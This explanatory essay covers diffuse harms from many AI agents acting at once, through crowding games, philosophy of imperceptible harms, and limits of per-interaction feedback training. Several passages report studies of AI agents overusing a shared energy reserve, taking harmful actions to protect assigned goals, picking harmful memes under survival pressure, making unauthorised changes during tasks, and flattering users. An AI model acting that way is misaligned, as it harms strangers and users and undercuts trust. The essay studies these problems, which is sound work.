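*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) used the minority game, a simplified El Farol problem in which players choose one of two sides. Those on the smaller side win a point and the others lose one. Each of the eleven agents ran on either Gemini 3.1 Pro or the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent outscored the weaker agents by 0.11 points a round. With two or three Pro agents this advantage disappeared, and with six, the Pro agents scored 0.33 points a round less than the weaker ones. When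 all eleven agents were Pro, they lost an average of 0.40 points each per round, whereas players tossing coins would lose about 0.25.

The paper also derives the point at which the advantage should vanish. Suppose each weaker agent slightly favours one side, choosing it with probability ½ + ε, and each stronger agent picks the opposite side with probability q. If stronger agents are a share f of the group, the two tendencies cancel out when 2ε(1 − f) = (2q − 1)f, which gives f = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1). Above that share, the side the stronger agents favour becomes the more crowded one. The estimates ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737 put the turning point at 14%, or between one and two agents in 11. This matches the experiment, but with only one to three runs per setting, the prediction could lie anywhere from 7% to 25%.

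In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had four agents compete for a resource that could serve two. Larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with 31.25% for coin tosses. The runs with larger and smaller models also differed in other ways, such as the personalities the researchers assigned. Some of the overload may have come from agents simply trying to use the resource too often. In a version with three agents and room for one, agents told to be optimistic overloaded the resource in 89% of rounds. Three agents that each tried 80% of the time, independently of one another, would overload it about as often.

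Competition can also exhaust a resource when agents don't think alike. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write selfish and public-spirited strategies as code, then simulated users who copied whichever assistants earned more. In groups of 64, much larger than those in earlier simulations such as GovSim (2024), selfish strategies took over and total earnings were low.

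### Different models, chance and communication

Mixing models helps in the simplest tests. When agents were trying to differ, Ballestero and colleagues found 8% agreement between different models and 27% between copies of the same model. Johnson, however, found that spreading seven agents over six different small models made overload worse when fewer than about half of the agents could use a resource at once. But the agents that did best under those conditions each chose at random, with odds set to match the available capacity, and identical agents that learned from experience did worst. The experiment is therefore better evidence for random choice than for using a single model.

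Asking a model to choose at random only partly works. When Ballestero and colleagues had models list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random, the picks of different copies still matched 12% of the time. Chong and colleagues gave every agent a private random number, but the stronger agents' choices followed the most obvious rule for using it only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made little difference in the two-road game.

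Ordinary software can make the random choice instead. If a model lists 50 suitable professors and a program picks one at random, 1,000 agents with the same list would send each professor about 20 emails. The user may get the thirtieth name on the list instead of the first, which matters little for a routine appointment but more for a festival's main speaker. Chong and colleagues show that in the minority game, the right amount of randomness also rises with the share of similar agents, and a single agent cannot know that share.

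Communication could let agents take turns. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata and colleagues (2025) studied agents that could talk to each other. According to Mori and Johnson's summary, the 20 agents formed social groups and attendance settled slightly above the bar's capacity. That is better than an empty or packed bar, but it doesn't solve the problem. Agents working for unconnected users usually can't talk to each other, and if they could, they could use that ability to fix prices as well as to share out restaurant tables.

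### From games to deployed agents

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often deployed agents choose the same target. Real requests differ in place, date and budget, which should spread agents out more than a game does, but this may not be enough. Ballestero and colleagues gave copies of a model different ages, jobs and levels of education, and the copies still matched each other more often than people did when trying to differ. The agents in the two-road game also chose alike despite having different travel histories.

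Real options also differ in quality. If one clinic is clearly the best, people phoning for themselves will crowd it too, so only the extra crowding is due to the shared model. Agents that run on different models may also see the same clinic at the top of the results if they use the same search engine.

Agents also get less feedback than the drivers in the experiment did. The drivers learned every day how long their journey had taken, and many still failed to adjust. An agent that emails a professor usually doesn't find out how many other agents have done the same, so it has even less chance to correct itself.

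## Can an act be wrong if it makes no noticeable difference?

An organiser whose agent emails one professor can truthfully say that the email hardly changes how full the professor's inbox is, and so can everyone else whose agent writes to the professor. Philosophers have argued about this defence for half a century, mostly using examples such as pollution, voting and eating meat. It is hardest to answer for consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences. They struggle to say why an act was wrong if the outcome would have been just as bad without it.

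### Beans and switches

In an example by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, retold in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), 100 bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. A week later they have qualms about doing it again, but they notice that each plate holds 100 beans and that nobody would miss one. So each bandit takes one bean from each of 100 plates. The villagers go hungry again, but each bandit can say that they took no noticeable amount from any villager.

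Glover answered by counting each bandit's contribution as a fraction of the harm instead of as zero. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explains that each bandit's share is still 100 beans, or one lunch.

Derek Parfit gave a harsher version of the example in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In the "bad old days", each of a thousand torturers turned a switch a thousand times on one victim's machine. No single turn made the pain noticeably worse, but a thousand turns caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, although no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

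Parfit thought these "harmless torturers" were acting just as wrongly as before. He listed ignoring tiny or imperceptible effects on many people as one of five mistakes in "moral mathematics". Suppose that a change too small to notice does not make pain worse. Then one turn hurts no more than none, two hurt no more than one, and so on, until a thousand turns hurt no more than none. That is absurd, so Parfit concluded that pain can get slightly worse without the victim noticing.

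The festival email case doesn't depend on this conclusion, because people can notice losing ten seconds. By Glover's arithmetic, a user whose agent writes to 360 strangers takes an hour of other people's time. That hour has to be weighed against the benefits, but it doesn't by itself make the emails wrong, since some recipients may be glad to get them.

### One chance in a thousand

Some acts seem to do no harm unless they cross a threshold. Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that consequentialists can condemn these acts too. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 are sold. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer who doesn't know the day's total has a 1-in-25 chance of causing an order for 25 more. The expected effect of each purchase is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken. In the same way, if one act in a thousand triggers a harm of size 1,000, each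 act has an expected harm of 1.

More generally, if n acts together cause a harm B and a benefit g, each has an expected harm of B/n and an expected benefit of g/n, so each is worth avoiding when B is greater than g. Kagan allows one exception, for someone who knows for certain that 66 other people will buy chickens today. That person can buy the 67th without affecting the order, because the butcher will order two crates either way.

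Kagan also argues that the case of Parfit's torturers does have a threshold. If someone asks the victim "Are you in pain?" at every setting, the victim will answer "no" at the first and "yes" at the last. The answer must change somewhere in between, even if only by a slight hesitation. At least one turn of the switch therefore changes how the victim feels, and any of the torturers might be responsible for it.

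### Buffers and blurred thresholds

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects that people can often tell that they are nowhere near a threshold. In Budolfson's example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If sales ever exceed 18,000, Richard will print 25,000 the next month. For one purchase to have an expected effect of one extra shirt, it would need about a 1-in-5,000 chance of triggering the larger print run. Because sales are so far below 18,000, the real chance is close to zero. Budolfson argues that meat supply chains contain similar buffers, and that even small buffers matter if they are reliable.

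The same reasoning applies to the server that fails above 1,000 requests a second and loses 50,000 visits each time it does. An extra request causes the crash only if exactly 1,000 others arrive in that second. Suppose the number of other requests follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30.

| Average number of other requests | Chance that one more causes the crash | Expected harm of one more |
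|---|---|---|
| 700 | practically zero | practically none |
| 900 | about 1 in 19,000 | 2.6 lost visits |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 75 | 665 lost visits |

Budolfson is right that the average harm, about 50 lost visits per request, is a poor guide. It is far too high for a server with plenty of spare capacity, but far too low for one that is nearly full. A user whose agent loads a page usually doesn't know how full the server is.

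*Reasons and Persons* doesn't settle how to treat buffers, but a blog post, *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), offers a reply. If a buffer is so large that one person's restraint is pointless, restraint by the whole group may be pointless too. If 2,000 of Richard's customers stopped buying T-shirts, he would still print 20,000. Consequentialism then implies the same choice for the individual and the group, so it doesn't defeat itself. Buffers can also change with use. If a website's owner buys capacity each month based on the previous month's traffic, every request adds a little to a later bill.

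Julia Nefsky raised a different objection in a 2011 reply to Kagan. If villagers overfish a lake, there may be no exact number of fish at which the population loses its ability to recover, just as no exact number of grains turns sand into a heap. In that case, no single catch triggers the collapse. In *Making a vague difference* (2024), Gunnemyr argues that Nefsky exposed serious gaps in Kagan's argument but did not show that its conclusion is false.

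Trust in strangers' emails is like the lake, because readers rarely lose it at one particular message. But an act can still do harm when the threshold is unclear. Each fish taken may slightly lower the chance of recovery, and each unwanted email may slightly lower the chance that the next one gets read. If so, each act does a little harm, and showing this doesn't require finding the exact point of collapse.

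Nefsky doesn't think people are free to ignore such harms. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), Nefsky argues that an act can help bring about a better outcome without making the difference between one outcome and another. This is possible only while the outcome is still open. Pouring a pint of water into a shared cart for thirsty people can help if the cart may otherwise stay half empty, but not if a machine is certain to fill it. In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo questions whether helping in this sense solves the problem.

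Walter Sinnott-Armstrong goes further in excusing individuals. The 2005 paper "It's Not My Fault" considers someone who drives an inefficient car just for fun, and finds no convincing moral principle that makes the drive wrong. The drive will not make climate change any worse. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks governments have to solve the problem and individuals should press them to do so.

One reply is to assign the drive a share of the total harm. Gesang's *Utilitarianism and Heuristics* discusses a formula that divides the drive's emissions by all the emissions responsible for climate change, then multiplies the result by the total harm. But this gives an average, which can be far from the effect of one more act, as the server example shows. The formula is more convincing for harms that rise steadily with volume, such as time spent reading email.

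### Complicity, fairness and "what if everyone did that?"

Some philosophers try to explain why such acts are wrong without measuring each act's effects. Parfit originally held that an act could be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, notes that Parfit based this view mainly on cases where several people together do more than enough to cause a harm, so no one person's act is necessary. Parfit withdrew the claim in a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, and argued that it is enough to judge each person's act by its expected effects.

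Christopher Kutz bases complicity on intention, so that anyone who means to do their part in a joint project is accountable for its results, even if their part made no difference. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, points out that many harms involve no joint project. Drivers don't set out together to warm the planet, nor do a hundred festival organisers who have never met set out to fill an inbox. Katz instead argues that a single purchase contributes causally to a wrong, and so can make the buyer complicit, even when it doesn't change the outcome.

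Nefsky's vending machine example shows why merely contributing may not matter. Two hikers are starving, and a machine sells food bars for $4 each but gives no change. Two passers-by put in $5 and $10, enough for three bars. If a third adds a quarter, the hikers still get three bars. Nefsky sees no moral reason to add the quarter just to be one of the contributors.

Garrett Cullity argues that if a group ought to prevent some harm and most members are doing their share, it is unfair for the others to leave the work to them. Glover objected that if two of eight people refuse to push a car uphill, the other six must push harder, but nobody has to vote harder because someone else stays at home. Nefsky adds that a task can hardly be someone's fair share of the work if it achieves nothing.

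The fairness argument nevertheless fits some uses of agents well. If most organisers let their agents write to only two professors, professors may keep reading such emails. An organiser whose agent writes to fifty then benefits from the other organisers' restraint. But the argument is weak before anyone has begun to hold back.

Asking what would happen if everyone did the same avoids that difficulty because the answer doesn't depend on what other people are doing, but this is also a weakness. If everyone phoned the same clinic at nine o'clock, nobody would get through, yet that doesn't mean nobody should phone. Similar reasoning left the quiet road nearly empty in the two-road game. Parfit warned that ignoring what others will actually do can be disastrous, so an agent that asked this question would also need some idea of how other agents were behaving.

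### When one organisation decides for millions

A user whose agent sends one email is roughly in the position of a harmless torturer. The provider is closer to a torturer in the bad old days, because a single decision produces many small effects. Suppose ten million users a week ask their agents to find a speaker, and the provider can have agents approach candidates one at a time or three at once. A policy of approaching three could add as many as 20 million emails a week, a total that no user chose and that would take about 55,600 hours to read.

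The objections that excuse individuals are much weaker at this scale. One extra customer won't make Richard print more T-shirts, but a decision that brings in 5,000 more will take sales past 18,000. Even if no exact number of fish marks the point of collapse, a fleet that takes nearly all of them has clearly taken too many. Sinnott-Armstrong, who excuses the afternoon drive, expects governments to act because their decisions do affect the total.

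So a provider with many users usually can't defend a policy by saying that each act makes no difference. The policy's benefits may still justify it. For example, an agent that approaches three candidates at once might find speakers sooner, and some professors might welcome the invitations.

The harm may still be hard to see if the emails go to 20 million different people rather than to the same few professors. Nobody then loses more than ten seconds, and the case against the policy depends on adding up small losses, as Glover did.

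### Users give the instructions

A provider could reply that its users ask for the emails. This is a good answer when someone tells an agent to write to 200 named people, because the user chose the total, which comes to 33 minutes of other people's time. It is a weaker answer for the festival organiser, who asked only for a speaker. The model and the platform's settings determined how many professors the agent approached, in what order and how soon. A user who leaves these choices to an agent may not know that it has made them.

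The provider can also know more than the user. A user can rarely rely on Kagan's exception for someone who knows the totals, but the provider could sometimes see that a clinic's line was free and let a call go ahead. If it can also see 40 of its agents writing to one professor, it can't claim it had no way of knowing. Such knowledge supports a moral responsibility, though legal liability is a separate matter.

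Responsibility may also be split between the company that trains a model and the platform where its copies act. The company influences whom the copies tend to choose, while the platform decides how often they can act. On iLands, the platform also gave agents a reason to look for paying customers. A company that has released a model for anyone to download can't later change every copy, but it chose how to train the model.

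Size matters too. Sage, with only ten agents, could still fairly say that its emails took up little reading time in total.

### Several providers share one commons

When several providers compete, each may again be able to argue that its own traffic makes no difference. Suppose three providers each send 600 requests a second to a server that can handle 1,000. If one stops, the other two still send 1,200 and the server still fails. But if all three cut their traffic to 330 requests a second, the total falls to 990 and the server stays up.

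Even then, a provider can rarely be sure that its restraint would be useless. If each of the other two has an independent 50% chance of cutting to 330, the third provider's cut has a 1-in-4 chance of keeping the site up. If a crash would lose the site 50,000 visits, the cut prevents the loss of 12,500 visits on average. Three companies can also talk to each other much more easily than a million users can.

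When the harm is to people's attention, one provider can reduce it alone. Sending ten million fewer emails a week saves recipients about 28,000 hours of reading time, even if every rival carries on as before.

Users might also switch to a less restrained rival. Venkatesh's *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* discusses this kind of problem, in which others would cause the harm anyway. How much this excuses a provider depends on how many users would leave. Suppose a provider's ten million users each send one email a week, and the provider halves that rate. If a fifth of them move to a rival and keep sending at the old rate, the total falls to six million instead of five million. The policy still prevents four million emails a week, and it would prevent none only if every user left.

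## Why does feedback on single interactions miss these harms?

The festival organiser asked only for a speaker, so the agent's training largely determined how many professors it emailed. Companies mostly train agents with per-interaction feedback, which is a rating, comparison or reward for a single conversation or task. This feedback tends to miss diffuse harms for five reasons, and collecting more ratings reliably fixes only one of them.

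### How ratings train an agent

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model produces two responses to the same request, and a person or another AI model picks the better one. An agent's response can be the whole record of a task, including any emails the agent sent. The company uses many such choices to fit a reward r(x, y), a score for response y to request x.

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It gives the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B:

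P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

The probability is 50% if the two scores are equal, 73% if A leads by one point, and 88% if A leads by two. Fitting the reward means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. The company then trains the agent to produce responses that score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

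This method treats requests as independent of each other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that one request and one response normally make up a complete episode, and that the response has no effect on the next request. This is a reasonable simplification for a chatbot that answers history questions. It fits an agent less well, because each email an agent sends adds to the professor's inbox before the next agent writes.

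### Rewards for finishing a task

Agents also learn from rewards that need no rater. A company can build a copy of a restaurant booking site, ask the agent to reserve a table, and have a program score the attempt 1 if the reservation exists at the end and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody else is using the copy, so the agent can load a page a thousand times without slowing the site for others, or hold a table for an hour without preventing anyone else from booking it.

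An agent trained on a site with no other users can learn habits that cause trouble on a busy one. Suppose a restaurant table becomes available at a random moment and is gone five minutes later. An agent that checks once an hour gets it about 8% of the time, while one that checks every five minutes always gets it. Training therefore rewards frequent checking and doesn't penalise the extra page loads.

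Checking only the final result can also hide harm to the user. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 models on 201 tasks and counted changes that the user had not authorised, such as a message sent after the agent guessed which email the user meant. Such changes occurred in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, and a program that checked only the goal would have passed all of those runs. But the benchmark counts only unauthorised changes, so it would treat an invitation that an organiser wanted sent as harmless, even if many other organisers' agents had written to the same professor.

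Another benchmark, *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), tests agents that talk to other people for a principal, such as by phoning a restaurant. It measures whether the agent protects the principal's private information and holds the principal's position under pressure. An agent could have both of these useful qualities and still tie up a busy phone line.

### The people harmed don't rate

Suppose that in one response to the organiser's request, the agent emails 50 professors and finds a speaker within an hour, while in another it emails three and takes two days. The organiser will probably prefer the faster response. The 47 extra professors lose about eight minutes in total, but nobody asks them to rate the agent.

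*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that a reward based on the pooled ratings of an unrepresentative group doesn't reflect society's preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives that pooled ratings distort social welfare on questions that the training data systematically misrepresent and that are important once people use the system. The organiser's rating leaves out a professor's time, which becomes important when agents contact strangers in large numbers.

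Users can give higher ratings to a chatbot's advice even when it is worse for someone outside the conversation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 1,604 people either read AI advice about an imagined quarrel or discuss a real one with a chatbot. Some participants got flattering advice and others didn't. Those who were flattered were 28% less willing to make amends in imagined quarrels and 10% less willing in real ones, but they rated the advice about 9% higher in quality. The other person in the quarrel had the most to gain from an apology but didn't rate the advice, and the flattering chatbot mentioned that person less often.

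Users' reactions can also penalise restraint. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict when a user would add a heart emoji to a chatbot's message. The model sometimes gave correct refusals low scores, because users rarely give refusals a heart. Users might react the same way to an agent that declined to email a fiftieth professor.

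### The harm is small beside the noise

Some users would mark an agent down for bothering strangers, but this could be hard to detect among everything else that affects ratings. Suppose ratings out of five have a standard deviation of one point, and one user in a thousand takes off a point because the agent emailed strangers. The average rating would fall by a thousandth of a standard deviation.

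To find this difference, a provider could compare tasks in which the agent emailed strangers with otherwise similar tasks in which it didn't. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a shift of δ standard deviations, the number of ratings needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² ≈ 15.7 / δ²

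The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With δ = 0.001, each group needs about 16 million ratings.

That is far more than companies have typically used to train a reward. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, used comparisons for 33,000 requests, and the more recent open model Tülu 3 used about a million pairs of responses. Han and colleagues used a million examples. If a provider split a million ratings evenly between the two groups, the smallest shift it could reliably detect would be about 0.0056 standard deviations, nearly six times the shift in the example.

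A large provider could still collect enough ratings. About 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each got ten messages a week and rated 0.1% of them, OpenAI would collect 12 million ratings a week and reach the required 32 million in under three weeks. Ratings of tasks that involve emailing strangers would build up more slowly, but the only obstacle is collecting a large enough sample.

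A bigger sample only gives a more precise measure of what users think, though. If agents that email more people find speakers sooner, users may rate them higher. With 16 million ratings in each group, the provider would then have very strong evidence that its users prefer the agents that send more emails.

### The same act gets the same score at any volume

Suppose a user asks for a table on Friday, and the agent phones a restaurant and books one. The reward gives this response a score of 2. An identical request and response would score 2 whether 100 agents or 10 million were making such calls in the same hour, because r(x, y) depends only on the request x and the response y.

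The harm can depend heavily on how many agents are calling. Suppose 270,000 restaurants each have a booking line like the one described earlier, which can handle 60 calls an hour and already gets 20 from people. If each agent makes one call an hour and the calls are spread evenly, a hundred agents would barely change the load, but 10 million would add 37 calls an hour to every line, bringing each to 57.

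| Agents calling | Calls per line each hour | Time one more call costs other callers | Reward for the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 45 seconds | 2 |
| 10 million | 57 | 6 hours 20 minutes | 2 |

One more call does about 500 times as much harm on the busy Friday as on the quiet one. If raters knew about both Fridays, they could lower the score to reflect the average harm, about 3 hours 10 minutes. That penalty would be about 250 times too large on the quiet Friday and half as large as it should be on the busy one.

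Raters may become stricter as agents become more common, and a company that retrains its model will account for this change. But the new reward will still give identical calls the same score, whether the line is empty or full.

This problem doesn't affect harms proportional to volume, such as the time people spend reading email. A rater can count ten seconds of reading time against each email without knowing how many other agents are sending email.

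### Shared costs cancel

In the Bradley–Terry formula, only the difference between the two responses' scores matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to both scores leaves the probability of each choice unchanged.

Suppose response A scores 2 and response B scores 1 before counting the professor's time, and a rater prefers A 73% of the time. If both responses send the same email, and the burden on the professor lowers each score by half a point, the scores become 1.5 and 0.5. The rater still prefers A 73% of the time, so the company can't learn the size of the burden from this comparison, even if the rater cares about the professor and knows exactly how large it is.

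When raters compare two responses, their choice can reflect the harm of sending emails only if the responses differ in how many they send. If an agent emails a stranger in 95% of its attempts at some task, two independent attempts will both send the email about 90% of the time. Exactly one sends it in 9.5% of pairs, and only those pairs can reveal whether raters would prefer that the agent not send it. These pairs become rarer as training makes sending more common.

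Comparing responses to different requests avoids this problem, because one task may involve an email and the other may not. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives theoretical reasons to expect that such comparisons can improve the quality of ratings in general. Direct scores, such as a mark out of five for each response, also avoid the problem. Either method works only if the raters take the professor's time into account.

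### Some costs arrive after the rating

An organiser can rate an agent as soon as it finds a speaker. The emails may also make professors less willing to read messages from strangers, but this would happen over the following weeks or months and would harm people who write to the professors later.

Early ratings can be wrong even when the rater bears the consequences. *RLHS* (2025) showed raters a simulation of what would happen after they took an AI consultant's advice, and trained the AI on the resulting ratings. This gave better outcomes than training on immediate ratings, both in three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people. But an organiser who looked back a year later would see a successful festival and wouldn't know that three professors had stopped reading invitations.

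Longer-term effects are also hard to predict from a single message. Han and colleagues could forecast changes in the rate of heart emojis very accurately, but they warn that whether users keep coming back is much harder to model. Meta can at least observe which of its users return, whereas no AI provider has a record of which email made a professor stop answering emails from strangers.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that safety assessments can also miss these harms when they concentrate on identifiable incidents. A harm that builds up through everyday use may never produce an incident to investigate. The paper suggests how this could happen by comparing AI with social media, but it doesn't measure any such harm.

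### Which gaps would more ratings close?

Critics sometimes treat all five gaps as built into this kind of training. They differ in what it would take to close them.

| Gap | Would more ratings of the same kind close it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The people harmed don't rate | No | More ratings from users give a better estimate of users' preferences |
| The harm is small beside the noise | Yes | Random error shrinks as the sample grows |
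| Harm depends on volume | No | r(x, y) has one value for each request and response |
| Shared costs cancel | Only if some pairs differ in cost | Comparisons reveal only differences between scores |
| Costs arrive later | No | The raters respond before the harm occurs |

When the harm of an act depends on how many others are under way, a score based only on the request and response cannot be right at every volume. More ratings, or kinder or better-informed raters, would not close this volume gap.

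The cancellation gap is also a mathematical limit, but it applies only when the responses being compared do equal harm to others. The noise gap isn't structural. The gaps caused by absent victims and delayed harms come from how companies collect ratings, so a company could ask the professors, or wait until the harm appears, and still use the same formula.

Feedback on single interactions can sometimes register a diffuse harm. A careful rater could see that one response sent 50 emails and another sent three, and subtract ten seconds of the recipient's time for each email. That would be about right for the harm to people's attention. But the rater would also need to know how much everyone else was using phone lines and servers to judge the harm to those.

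### Can rules or better-informed raters fill the gaps?

Companies often give paid raters guidelines, so a rating doesn't have to reflect only the rater's own interests. Han and colleagues combined users' reactions with two rewards from trained annotators, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, quoted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break safety codes that protect other people. The constitution also generally holds Claude to a higher standard for actions that nobody asked for, which would apply to an agent that decides for itself to email 50 professors.

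A rule against sending more than three unsolicited emails per task would let a rater mark down that agent without hearing from the professors or waiting for them to lose trust. It would therefore do much to solve the problems of absent victims and delayed harm. But if a thousand users give their agents such a task, the rule permits 3,000 emails, and if ten million do, it permits 30 million. Whoever writes the rule needs to know roughly how many users there will be. Similarly, the officials who write building codes have to consider the whole town, which a contractor's client does not.

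An AI rater could instead read the current total before giving a score. If 10 million agents are phoning restaurants, it can mark down a call that would have been fine with fewer agents calling. The reward then becomes r(x, y, n), where n is the number of agents acting, so it accounts for volume. But this is no longer feedback on a single interaction, because someone has to count what all the other agents are doing. The agent also needs n as an input when it acts. Otherwise it gets high scores for a call on some evenings and low scores for the same call on others, and can only learn what works best on average.

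Knowing the total may not be enough either. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports an experiment with 960 runs in which four agents requested shares of a common resource. Telling the agents where a cap was set changed how much they requested, even though the cap itself stayed the same. But agents' responses to such information can make things worse. In the two-road experiment described earlier, a warning about what other drivers would do left one road nearly empty.

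Many users also care about strangers, and their ratings would reflect some of the harm. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asked people to judge ways of dividing money in a game where one side decides the split. Participants considered an equal split the most appropriate, both when a person decided and when a language model decided on someone's behalf. By that standard, an agent should give some weight to other people's losses.

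People may apply a lower standard when they give the instructions themselves. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues had people instruct either a human or an AI agent to report die rolls, with profitable false reports taking money from a charity. The 600 people giving instructions were more likely to ask for false reports when the agent was an AI. Lying at a charity's expense is much worse than sending a polite email, but the result suggests that people's views of what is fair don't reliably predict what they will ask an agent to do. Even a considerate user can't object to the other 49 emails if they see only the name of the speaker who agreed.

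### How trained agents treat other people's costs

Models learn from much more than users' ratings, including safety rules and a vast amount of human writing, so they might take harm to strangers into account anyway. Recent experiments provide only indirect evidence on this, because none had an agent run an errand for a user that caused small harms to many human strangers.

Models seem to give third parties some weight, though less than they give users. *Social Priors* (2026) had a model make 2,272 choices between tasks that would benefit different parties, then fitted a value to each kind of task with the Bradley–Terry formula. Helping the user scored 1.57 points higher than helping a third party, which implies that the model would choose the user's task about 83% of the time if the two were otherwise alike. Helping a third party scored 1.25 points higher than a task that benefited only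 the model.

An agent may therefore accept a small harm when the user's goal is important. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested this trade-off in the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They first had it compare goals by importance and harms by severity, from short delays to 100 deaths. They then asked whether it would commit a given harm to save a given goal. Adding the effects of importance and severity explained more than half of the variation in its answers to new combinations of goal and harm. A model that decides this way would accept a trivial harm for a moderately important goal every time the choice came up. Each harm also had a single severity score, which doesn't account for how many other agents are doing the same thing.

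Agents sometimes give up something of their own when they can see who needs it. In one experiment in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), an agent had just enough places in a shared computing queue to finish its work on time. A second agent then arrived and could do nothing unless the first gave way. Of the five models, Grok 4.3 was the most likely to give way, followed by GPT-5.5. The least likely model was 17 percentage points behind Grok.

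In that study, Claude helped other AI agents, but unevenly. When given the chance, Claude Opus 4.8 shared resources 51% of the time with a GPT-5.5 agent labeled "Opus 4.8", but only 15% of the time with an Opus agent labeled "GPT-5.5". In another test, Claude nearly always helped when another agent expressed severe distress, and nearly always stayed on its own task when the agent expressed moderate distress or none. A professor who deletes an unwanted email from an agent doesn't express any distress to it.

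Agents take less care when the harm falls on a shared resource and nobody complains. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a model drew electricity from a reserve that refilled over time. Each was told only to keep its own power on, and they couldn't communicate. GPT, Gemini and Grok models all preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, they requested an average of 1.21 times as much as the reserve could replace over the first 12 rounds. Within five to seven rounds, the reserve fell below the level at which it refilled fastest, although the researchers calculated that the agents could have sustained it. Each request served the agent that made it, so a rater looking at one request at a time would have had little reason to object.

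The energy experiment doesn't show whether training caused the problem. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three stages of training in seven families of small open models. The base models were trained only to predict text, the next versions also on demonstrations of good answers, and the final versions on preferences or rewards as well. Copies of each model played games for 200 rounds and could see up to 40 past rounds. The table gives the share of cooperative choices, averaged over four levels of payoff.

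| Cooperative choice | Base | After demonstrations | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute to a shared pool | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Take less from a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Pay to give others a larger benefit | 54% | 14% | 10% |

Most of the decline came from training on demonstrations, before any training on preferences or rewards, so the results don't show that ratings made the models selfish. The base models' scores are also hard to interpret, because a model choosing at random between the two options in each decision would have cooperated half the time. The later versions may have cooperated less partly because they were better at following prompts that set long-run payoff as the objective.

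Training a model to be helpful may also reduce its concern for those who can't rate its responses, such as animals. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that training a model to be generally helpful lowered its compassion for animals more than training it to write code did, both with demonstrations and with reinforcement learning. But on a broader test of moral reasoning in several languages, the two models trained with reinforcement learning scored about the same, at 28.0% and 25.9%.

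An agent's circumstances after training also matter. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), agents chose which memes to publish, sometimes under pressure to earn enough to survive. All ten models chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by 14.83 percentage points on average. The leading models also mentioned the harm in their reasoning far less often. The agents on iLands faced a milder version of this pressure, because they needed tokens to stay active.

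Rewarding agents for a group's success doesn't guarantee that they will keep contributing to it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained a model on a collective reward and tested a smaller version, Avalon-M1-Mini, in a game where players could pay into a shared pool. Contributions peaked after 100 steps of training, collapsed by step 150 and had only partly recovered by step 200. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed close to the maximum throughout.

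## Can training make an agent count its share of the total?

A rating of a single task doesn't account for the strangers the task affects or the other agents doing the same thing. Four changes to training could partly correct this: written principles, a penalty in the reward, a score based on the difference an agent makes, and practice among other agents.

### Written principles

A company can train its model on a written description of how the model should behave. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 people sending it the same message and to look for the best way to respond to all of them. Anthropic reasons that Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices" because so many people send it messages.

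Anthropic uses this exercise mainly to deal with bad intentions. In its example, most people who ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined are probably curious or worried about safety, so Claude can answer. Other tasks may be so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million would misuse its help. The festival organiser's request would easily pass this test, because all 1,000 organisers mean well.

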